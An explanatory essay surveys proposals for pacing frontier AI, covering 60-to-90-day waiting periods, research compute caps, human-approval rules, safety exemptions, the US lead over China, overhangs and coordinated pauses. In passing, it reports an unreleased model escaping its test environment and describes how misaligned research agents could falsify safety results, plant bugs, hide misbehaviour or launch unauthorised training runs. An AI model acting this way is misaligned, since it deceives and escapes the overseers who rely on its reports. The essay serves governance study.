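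The success rate also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. If agents improve and staff respond by giving them harder jobs, the rate could stay at 46% while AI does far more of the research. A company could also lower its rate to stay under a limit by giving agents tasks they have no chance of completing. None of this measures how much faster the models improve. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures because research has other bottlenecks. For example, an agent might write an experiment in ten minutes that then needs two weeks of chip time to run.

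Outside testers face a related problem. In its November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A better definition appears in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Under this definition, agents "automate most internal research and engineering" once a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This measures what the agents contribute, so useless code would not count. No company will run the experiment, so Clymer and colleagues suggest watching indirect signs, such as the amount of code that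 agents write, the length of the tasks they can do, and how helpful staff find them. They describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

### A waiting period for new models

The most concrete proposals restrict which models may do the research, rather than setting a percentage. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, and the fourth is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei describes AI's part in AI research as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to make their chips' mathematical operations more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other, future models might build their own successors, which would build theirs, without any human intervention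 or understanding.

To draw a line between the two, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. If a company finished such a model on 1 March and the wait was 60 days, its agents would have to run on older models when doing capabilities research until 30 April.

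Under the California bill SB 27, a very large developer could not use a new model to automate its own frontier research for a set time, as Lifland and colleagues explain. It could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. Anthropic has adopted a similar 14-day rule as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company can use the new model for safety and security work immediately.

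Researchers also call this a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) distinguishes it from a freeze, under which companies may never use models above a chosen level of capability for AI research. Under a lag, the models that companies may use keep improving but stay some months behind the newest. A freeze stops that improvement, but someone has to choose a capability level and measure it, so a freeze has the same difficulties as any other limit on results.

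A lag is fairly easy to audit. In a supplement to their compute proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that an auditor could verify one using the same disclosures. The log would record which model each internal agent ran on and which research jobs it launched, so the auditor could look for jobs that trace back to a model that was too new. The auditor wouldn't have to estimate what share of the research AI had done.

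But the waiting period limits how new the model doing the work can be, not how much of the work it does, so it doesn't draw the line that Amodei describes. On the 61st day, a company could let the model design, train and test its successor with no human involved, then wait 60 days and let the successor do the same. Full recursive self-improvement would be slower but still legal, and other rules would be needed to keep people involved.

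Activities at the mundane end of the spectrum can also have large effects. Writing efficient chip operations, or kernels, is one example, and the invented kernel discussed earlier was worth about 100,000 extra chip-hours a month. Dean and Larsen list data filtering as a central capabilities activity. An AI system that only wrote kernels and cleaned data could speed up progress considerably.

Companies could also exploit the word "significantly". One large upgrade would start a 60-day wait, but ten small ones that added up to the same gain might not start any. SB 27 avoids this by counting from the last change to the model's weights (its parameters), however small. But a company that found a flaw on day 59 and retrained the model to correct it would then have to start waiting again, so it might put off the repair.

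The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public. As *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument, releasing a powerful model is risky because users may get around its safeguards, but using it to build its successor is riskier, so a company that doesn't trust its model enough to release it shouldn't use it to build the next one. Patel's version would also stop companies from secretly doing research with models far ahead of anything the public has seen. However, rivals could start using the released model for their own research while its developer was still waiting. Lifland and Dean therefore distinguish lags that apply only inside the company from "uniform" ones that apply to outside users too.

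### What two months would buy

A wait of 60 days can delay later models by more than 60 days, because slower research on one model also postpones the next. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability of the model that the agents run on, and that this ability would grow at a rate r without a wait. With a wait of length L, the agents always use a model that is L behind the newest, so the new growth rate g satisfies

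g = r × e^(−g × L)

A two-month wait stretches the time ability takes to double from six months to about 7.3 months, or from one month to two. In the second case, the agents' model is always half as able as the newest one, so research goes half as fast. A 14-day wait stretches a one-month doubling time to about 1.3 months.

The faster the loop would run, the more a fixed wait slows it. This fits Amodei's description of the waiting period as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. It also means the wait has the least effect at the beginning. A cap on the share of compute used for research has a large effect immediately, but growth in total compute gradually offsets it. Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two because they are most effective at different times. They were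 replying to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers blocking internal use to reallocating compute.

Two more detailed estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. One is Lifland's, and the other is in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
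| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The two estimates agree well, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same project's modelling. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues during the wait, using a model only slightly behind the newest. In his first essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would give an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period alone would not.

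Lifland makes a similar objection. He thinks the idea is promising and that even Anthropic's 14 days have some value, partly as practice, but that a 60- to 90-day wait would not slow an intelligence explosion nearly enough. His estimates also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. If companies could avoid the rule by making small upgrades, the delay would be shorter. He wants a longer wait and is more optimistic than Amodei about caps on research compute.

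Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, disputes an assumption behind all five principles. He argues that Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that in practice safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a longer wait would not be enough, because a company can spend 90 days running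 tests that would never have revealed the danger.

### How much does a person have to do?

Another way to limit automation is to require human approval. In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval.

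A requirement for human approval could cover every change to the code, every experiment, every large training run, or only the finished model. People at OpenAI already decide whether to scale up or deploy a system, so OpenAI would already satisfy the loosest version, which would slow nothing. Parekh describes the present as a middle stage, in which AI does most of the work while people supervise, but supervision could mean reading every line or skimming a weekly summary that another agent wrote.

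The strict versions would limit the pace of research to how fast people can read and understand it, which is probably close to what the scientists had in mind. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand each one. That is 167 hours of reading, a full working day for 21 people. If the agents propose 10,000, the company needs 208 reviewers or has to run fewer experiments. But the company would have a strong incentive to cut each review from ten minutes to one, and an auditor could not detect this by counting signatures.

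Clymer and colleagues recommend that, by the time agents do most of the research, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. Developers should also not rely on AI to assess the evidence for safety without a compelling reason to trust it, and should be able to detect agents that misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

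An auditor could test this kind of understanding by asking staff to explain a safety evaluation without help from an agent, which seems more informative than counting approvals. But this test wouldn't limit the pace, because a company that understood its safety evaluations perfectly could still automate everything else. The paper's other two recommendations, on warning governments about new dangers and preventing theft of the software, don't limit the pace either.

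### Should safety research have to wait?

A ban on AI help in research might gain people a few months, but it would also slow the safety research that the extra time is for. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher, which is one of its reasons for building one. The same agent can write experiments on both deception and training efficiency.

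Safety research may also need a head start. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed them up. Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The biggest reason for the gap is the quality of feedback, on which the capabilities areas average 7.5 and the safety areas 3.4. An agent can easily tell whether a change made training cheaper, but it is much harder to tell whether an idea in alignment theory is right.

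These ratings average one person's judgements with those of three chatbots, and the author is quite uncertain about them. A commenter disagreed about the length of the tasks, arguing that once agents can do week-long jobs well, improving them further requires week-long tests, while many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. If so, safety research might benefit from automation sooner than the ratings suggest. Either way, there is a case for the post's suggestion that companies use each new model only for safety research for its first month. Anthropic's 14-day wait, with its exemption, is a shorter version of this.

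However, exempting safety research brings back the problem of classifying research. An auditor checking a waiting period would otherwise need to know only the model's age and whether it was doing research, but now also has to decide whether that research was about safety. Anthropic promises not to use the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This tests intention, so an interpretability project would pass even if its results later led to a better design. Amodei's proposed law concerns use that enhances capabilities, which is closer to a test of effect, so somebody has to predict the effect.

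Another difficulty is that researchers remember what they learn. If a new model helps a safety team find out why training sometimes goes wrong, the team can tell its colleagues over lunch, and the log would show only exempt work. The forum post also warns that several of its suggestions for automating safety research could accidentally speed up the automation of capabilities research.

Another objection is that the exemption gives the newest and least tested model some of the most sensitive work in the company. Clymer and colleagues describe how misaligned agents could falsify the results of safety experiments, plant bugs that delay the research, or fail to report bad behaviour in the systems they monitor. A capabilities team would probably notice if an agent's new training method didn't work, but a safety team might not find out until much later that its agent had falsely reported that a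 model was trustworthy.

Much of this depends on the difference between studying a new model and using it as a researcher. Safety teams need to study the model during the wait, by testing it, examining its internals and trying to make it misbehave. They don't necessarily need it to design the tests or interpret the results, and could use an older model that they know better. During a 60-day wait this would usually be only a small disadvantage, because the older model would be only slightly behind. The disadvantage would grow if models began doubling in ability every month or two, and under a freeze it would keep growing for as long as newer models improved. A narrow exemption for studying the model therefore makes sense for a short lag, but a long freeze would need a broader one, with more checking of what the agents do.

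## Slower than what, for how long and on what conditions?

Even if the companies agreed to measure progress by pretraining loss on one shared text, they would still have to decide what counts as slow, when the slowdown ends, and whether a company must keep to it while its rivals don't.

### Last year's pace, the company's plan, or what would have happened

The easiest comparison is with the past. By METR's figures, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Halving the recent rate would give 0.078 a year, which is still about three and a half times the pace of 2022 to 2025. A chief executive could then truthfully announce that progress had slowed by half, even though it was still much faster than when the 2023 letter asked for a pause. Amodei seems to expect something like this, since he follows his call for a slower pace with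 the words "Progress will still seem fast."

A company can also be slow compared with its own plans. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced its next models would not begin pretraining until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Outsiders can't easily check such a delay, because they never saw the plan. Schedules also slip for ordinary reasons, and a company that gets credit for delays has a reason to plan optimistically. A run that starts six weeks late can also use methods developed in the meantime, so the January model may be more capable than the November one would have been.

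For safety, the comparison that matters is with what would otherwise have happened, because the purpose of a slowdown is to gain time before models become dangerous. The AI Futures Project's definition of pacing, which concerns the date at which developers reach a given capability level, fits this comparison. It turns a slowdown into a number of months, but one of the two dates is imaginary. Take a loss of 0.70 as the specified level and 0.76 as the starting point. If loss falls by 0.078 a year, companies get there in 9.2 months. The delay depends on how fast they would have gone without the slowdown:

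| Yearly fall in loss without a slowdown | Time to reach 0.70 | Delay, if companies actually take 9.2 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.078 | 9.2 months | None |
| 0.156 | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 0.312 | 2.3 months | 6.9 months |

In the first row, progress would have slowed anyway, perhaps because the easy improvements had run out, and the companies did nothing special. In the last row, AI would have sped up its own development so much that the rate doubled again. An auditor would see the same models on the same dates in all three cases.

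Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a slightly different baseline. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack argues that pacing might not delay progress at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a company that worked more steadily might reach the same capabilities just as early. If so, the company might have fewer accidents on the way, but it would be pacing only by Parrack's definition and not by the AI Futures Project's, because dangerous capabilities would arrive on the same date.

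OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested another baseline, human ability. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, argues for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman added that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If human capabilities include what people can do with AI, every better model would help to raise the limit on the next one.

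### A date, a milestone, or both

A fixed term is easy to write down and to check. The 2023 letter asked for six months. But the end date doesn't depend on whether the work the pause was meant for is finished. If researchers needed eight months to build a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, a six-month pause would end two months too early. If they needed only three, it would hold up useful technology for three months longer than necessary.

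Ending a slowdown at a safety milestone, as Pachocki proposed for limits on loss, fixes this, but nobody knows how long reaching the milestone would take. If the milestone is demanding, the slowdown could last for decades, and a company losing money or market share will be tempted to decide that its monitoring is now good enough. Altman's "confidence in safety measures" is a weaker condition than a milestone, since a person can become more confident even if nothing has improved.

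Anthropic's voluntary measures include both kinds of ending. The table combines details from Constantin and from Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

| Measure | Stated size or term | What would end or change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later start for pretraining the next models | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
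| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | No date | Better misuse classifiers |
| Wait before using a new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days | An experiment, which may grow longer |
| Transfer of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards | Dozens moved, more than 100 moving | The first group moved indefinitely |

The first measure sensibly combines a minimum term with a condition, so the company can't declare success after a week or end the delay before the work is done. But it has no test for whether the condition has been met. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the extra time is mainly for securing the model's weights and improving its alignment, but Anthropic hasn't published a standard for either and will judge its own progress. The release pause also lacks such a test, and it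 doesn't slow development, because the company can keep training models that the public never sees.

The staff transfers may matter more than the dates. They include several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads, and the first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Rebuilding a team takes longer than restarting a training run, which a company can do in a day. But if agents now do much of the work, losing a hundred people slows research less than it would have two years ago.

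A government could end a slowdown when it has finished its own preparations. The AI Futures Project treats a complete pause as a stopgap until officials have set up rules under which training can resume. It would ultimately prefer to cap the risk from each company, as estimated by independent assessors, for example at less than 1% existential risk per month. Because the risk accumulates, a company that stayed at that limit would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year and a 21% chance within two, so a monthly limit also needs a limit on the number of months. The project admits that such estimates are subjective, which makes the rule less robust against a malicious or incompetent government.

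### A slowdown as long as the lead

For Amodei, how long a slowdown can last depends on the competition with China. His second essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still thinks there is room to slow down. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chip exports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. On this view, a slowdown can last until the United States has given up as much of its lead as it is willing to lose.

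The lead is short, however. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He also hopes to gain an extra year or two, and a little arithmetic shows when both can be true. Suppose the lead is L months of progress at the normal pace, American companies slow to a fraction p of that pace, and Chinese companies continue at a fraction c. The lead is gone after

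L ÷ (c − p) months

and by then the American companies have delayed their own models by

(1 − p) × L ÷ (c − p) months

If American companies have a nine-month lead and slow to half pace while Chinese companies continue at full pace, the lead lasts 18 months and the delay is nine months. As long as Chinese companies stay at full pace (c = 1), the delay equals the lead however much American companies slow down. The American pace affects only how quickly the lead is used up. But if Chinese companies also slow, to three quarters of their normal pace, the lead lasts 36 months and the delay is 18.

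So Amodei's year or two probably requires China to slow down as well, by agreement or otherwise. The AI Futures Project thinks China would slow down somewhat even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. Export controls would also help slow China down. It is unclear how large these effects are, and a company that gets fewer ideas from its rivals may put more effort into developing its own.

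Parrack thinks that measuring the lead in months of research misses the main American advantage, which is computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead that would take years to close. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack converts into research that is about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, which agrees with the exponent in Gan's model. A company with this advantage that slowed until its rival caught up could then speed up again and stay level using only part of its compute.

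The figures allow a rough test of the 15% cap on research compute. A laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute can match the rival's research using about 29% of its current research compute, if both now devote the same share of their compute to research. Cutting that share from 66% to 15% would leave the laboratory with 23% of its current research compute. At equal capability, the American laboratory would do research about 11% more slowly than the Chinese one. It could sustain this for a while if it began several months ahead, but not for many years unless it kept adding chips faster than its rival.

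Parrack also counts the compute left over for running AI. If China has one unit and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 17 times as much left for everything else. If three American companies each spend half a unit, the ratio falls to 15, which hardly changes the conclusion. Theft is a more serious problem for the argument. Parrack concedes that the American lead is largely an illusion if China can take it overnight by stealing model weights or copying algorithms, and gives this as a reason to slow down and improve security. Another weakness is that the ratio compares whole countries. If China pooled its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate, each American company would have a smaller advantage over that project than it now has over any one Chinese company.

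The essay assumes that pacing is justified on safety grounds and considers only how much of it the United States can manage. Lifland starts from what safety requires, and thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up their work.

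Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This fallback, a slowdown limited by the US lead, is close to Amodei's main plan. They disagree partly about China and partly about how hard alignment is. The lead may be enough if a year of work on current models would solve most of the alignment problem, as Amodei hopes, but if that takes ten years, even careful use of the lead would only postpone the difficulty.

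### Promises that depend on nobody else

The simplest promise a company can make is to slow down regardless of what its competitors do. OpenAI has slowed down on its own more than once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. According to Parekh, it also paused training of its most capable models in September. OpenAI made both decisions after something had gone wrong. A promise made in advance is more useful to other companies because they can plan on it.

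Anthropic once made such a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and the company explained that this would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if a careful company stopped alone, it would leave less careful ones to develop the most advanced AI.

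Nine months later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run so that its security and alignment work could catch up. This looks rather like what the old policy would have required, but nobody could have relied on it. Parekh describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Amodei calls them first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Amodei does make one firm-sounding promise in the second essay, where he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and not on any other company.

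A unilateral slowdown may also harm a company less than companies fear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, since they had the whole essay to react to and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

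### Promises that depend on risk or on rivals

Other promises take effect only under stated conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, commits the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "critical" level, until the company has specified good enough safeguards for that level. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches this level in self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research, or if AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months.

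This pledge is unusually clear because it names the trigger, the action and the condition for resuming, and uses a past year as a fixed baseline. It is harder to apply. By METR's loss figures, progress is already seven times as fast as it was before February, but that baseline can't simply be swapped for OpenAI's. OpenAI's test compares generations of models, and much of the improvement in 2024 came from reasoning training, whose effects loss doesn't measure. The pledge is conditional on risk, but its standard can also depend partly on competitors, because the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly.

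Companies can keep promises that depend on their rivals without ever slowing down. If Anthropic promises to slow down when OpenAI does, and OpenAI promises to slow down when Anthropic does, neither has to slow down until the other does. One has to go first, or both have to start on an agreed date. They also need to say what evidence would count, since each can see its own training runs but not the other's. A useful promise might read "we will cut research to 15% of our compute within 30 days of an auditor confirming that these three companies have signed the same commitment", but no leading company has published anything so specific.

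In 2023, before most of these events, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, worked out a fuller scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The developer notifies the others, who pause related work of their own.
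4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when the model or the precautions meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange a pause. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other in advance to pause, or all hire the same auditor and pause if any of their models failed. A government might also require the procedure by law. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a major obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to stop developing products can look like a cartel.

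The third step solves the problem of who goes first, because a failed test starts the pause for everyone. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. GovAI's scheme would have required this, and Anthropic's delay might then have begun this summer rather than in November. The second step is the weak point. A developer that reports a failure stops itself as well as its rivals, so it may prefer not to look very hard for one. A shared auditor would reduce this temptation.

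The companies have not yet settled these questions. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be hard to reach. OpenAI's essay of 30 November asks for shared limits. It also asks for safeguards before each step up in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Parekh points out that the essay names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

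### Principle 5: no more capability without more safety

Amodei wants the coordination to come from the law. His second essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and then, as its fifth principle for legislation, pacing the frontier itself. In September he considered two methods: limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research, and blocking models that cross capability thresholds. He now prefers the second. A qualified agency would stop companies from training or deploying a model that crosses a threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

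The word "corresponding" means that Principle 5 would slow a company only if its safeguards improved more slowly than its models. That fits Amodei's description of pacing as taking adequate time. It also gives companies a reason to invest in safety, which a compute cap doesn't, because a cap applies equally to careful and careless companies. But the agency would have to decide how much improvement in alignment corresponds to, say, ten more points on a capability index, and there is no accepted way to do that.

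This and the power to block internal training runs in Amodei's second principle would together amount to something close to a licence to train, in Parekh's words, even when no harm was imminent. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doesn't think a process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment isn't good enough yet.

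To slow the frontier now, Lifland would rather cap research compute. But the AI Futures Project agrees that a risk-based rule would be the best eventual system, because it would reward companies for using safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. It doesn't think anyone could run such a system well today. A cap needs an auditor who can classify computing jobs, which is difficult, but Principle 5 needs an agency that can tell whether a new kind of AI is safe, which researchers are still trying to work out.

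Parekh adds that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while a capability threshold would not. That is true of a cap on a company's total compute. Dean and Larsen's cap would shift most of the chips to serving customers, so its effect on demand would depend on how much more AI customers wanted to buy.

### What builds up in the meantime

When a slowdown ends, companies may be able to catch up quickly using chips, data and ideas they gathered while it lasted. This stored progress is called an overhang. If it is large enough, it can cancel the time gained by the slowdown.

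Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and agents keep improving methods and data until January, so the run then starts from a better position. The model shows a larger effect from the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, because that wait slows research itself and recurs with each new model.

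The same idea works for any complete stop. Let T be its length in months and s the fraction of the missed progress that builds up and becomes usable at the end. Assume that companies then use it all at once. A capability that was x months away when the stop began arrives late by

T − x months, if x is less than s × T

(1 − s) × T months, if x is more than that

If a 12-month pause has an s of 0.75, nine months of progress arrive when it ends. A dangerous capability that was six months away arrives six months late, in month 12, while one that was two years away arrives only three months late. If s is 1, all the progress builds up during the pause, and anything more than a year away isn't delayed.

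What builds up depends on the limit:

| Limit | What companies can store | What they mostly lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay to one pretraining run | Methods, data and new chips | Some weeks with the new model |
| All chips reserved for customers | New chips and untested ideas | Experiments and training |
| Cap on the research share | New chips, which serve customers for now | Experiments they had no room for |
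| Cap on the size of training runs | New chips and methods from small experiments | Experience with large runs |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Pretraining methods they may not fully use | Lessons from models below the limit |
| Waiting period | At most the newest models | Research that those models would have done |

Ending a limit on research is likely to release less sudden progress than ending a limit on particular models, because experiments that were never run leave no results to use later. However, a company can keep adding chips while its research is limited. Suppose it cuts research from 66% to 15% of its compute for a year, while its total compute grows fourfold. If it returns to 66% on the day the cap ends, its research compute rises 4.4-fold that day.

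Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of the consequences if one ignores the effect of better models on research. At the end of the year, the company has the capability it would otherwise have had about five months earlier. It reaches the capability it would have had at the end of that year about four months late, and the capability it would have had a year after that only about two months late. If the effect of better models is included, the delay lasts longer, because the company would also be doing its research with weaker agents. But a growing stock of chips would still gradually reduce part of the delay.

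A sudden jump also causes harm that these delays don't capture. Suppose each new model normally represents three months of progress. After the pause with s at 0.75, companies would advance three generations at once, and researchers would never see the two models in between. Amodei wants extra time because current models are worth studying, but a year spent studying them may teach researchers little about a model three generations newer. If misbehaviour tends to appear gradually from one generation to the next, researchers would also miss the early signs of it in the skipped models.

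Lifting the limit gradually would avoid most of this. A regulator could raise a research cap from 15% by five percentage points every two months, and stop whenever a new model failed its tests. At that pace, the cap would take nearly two years to get back to 66%. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests that a cap on the capability of models used for AI research could rise over time. Companies would have to agree to the schedule before the slowdown began, because the one with the largest stock of unused chips and ideas would gain the most from a sudden end.

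## How can anyone tell whether a promised or forecast slowdown has happened?

People who write forecasting questions have to define a slowdown before they know what will happen, because someone must later decide whether the answer is yes or no. Users of a forecasting site estimate the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, and the site later scores their estimates. Metaculus, one such site, ran two questions on whether leading AI companies would hold back before 2026.

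### Announcements, actions and effects

Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether the labs would commit to constraining their AI's capabilities. It opened in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, and closed at the end of 2025. At least three signatories had to be "Frontier Labs" when they signed. Manifold, a betting site, hosts a copy of the question, also titled *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, which lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the labs that qualified in April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would also have qualified if they had used about ten times more training compute. Forecasters at one point gave the statement a 10% chance. Late in 2025 their estimate fell from 2.8% to 0.5% in a week, and Metaculus resolved the question as "No".

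The other question was Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). Under the criteria in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, the answer would be yes if at least one of the three companies announced before 1 January 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, and cited safety reasons. The forecast fell from 5% to 3%, then to 2.5%, and stood at 0.1% by October 2025. None of the three is known to have made such an announcement in time.

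Both questions depend on announcements, so they are easy to settle but are poor measures of a slowdown. Three companies could have signed a statement and changed nothing. A company could also have announced a pause on all training runs above a size it had no plans to reach, and that would have counted as a yes under the question's wording.

Metaculus also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, depending on whether the joint statement appeared. The combined forecast was May 2030 with the statement and April 2028 without it. The gap doesn't mean that forecasters expected the statement itself to delay AGI by two years. A frightening accident, for example, might make companies more likely to promise restraint, and would probably also lead governments to step in.

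Other questions depend on what companies do. *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a market offered through the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet, pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons before 2027, as verified from the New York Times. Under that wording, a one-day pause of a single project would be enough. Traders at one point put the probability at 13%.

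Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* requires an announcement and a concrete action, with safety as the main reason. Delaying a product counts as an action, so a company could meet these requirements without slowing its research. The company must also have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI was still private when it paused some training in August 2026, so traders could dispute whether a private company's valuation counts as a market capitalisation.

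The most ambitious question is a Manifold market on a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027. It requires at least two of these:

- at least three of the top five AI-producing countries sign a formal agreement to limit or pause some kinds of AI development
- at least three of the top five AI laboratories publicly commit to significant voluntary slowdowns and carry them out
- at least three of those five countries put up substantial regulatory barriers to rapid development.

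The slowdown must also be explicitly connected to safety concerns and be "a material change from the previous development pace". This is the only one of these questions that requires a change in the pace of development, but it includes no way to measure that change. The market specifies a ranking for identifying the top five countries but none for the top five laboratories.

A forecasting question can also cover only whether progress slowed, regardless of the cause. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks whether progress on a standard test of general knowledge will stall for at least four years, and suggests defining a stall as an improvement of less than 2%. Anyone could check that, but the answer wouldn't show whether companies had held back or run out of ideas. For questions with no clear source for the answer, the list proposes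 that a panel, called a "resolution council", make its best judgement. The list describes the boundary between resolvable and unresolvable questions as "fairly arbitrary".

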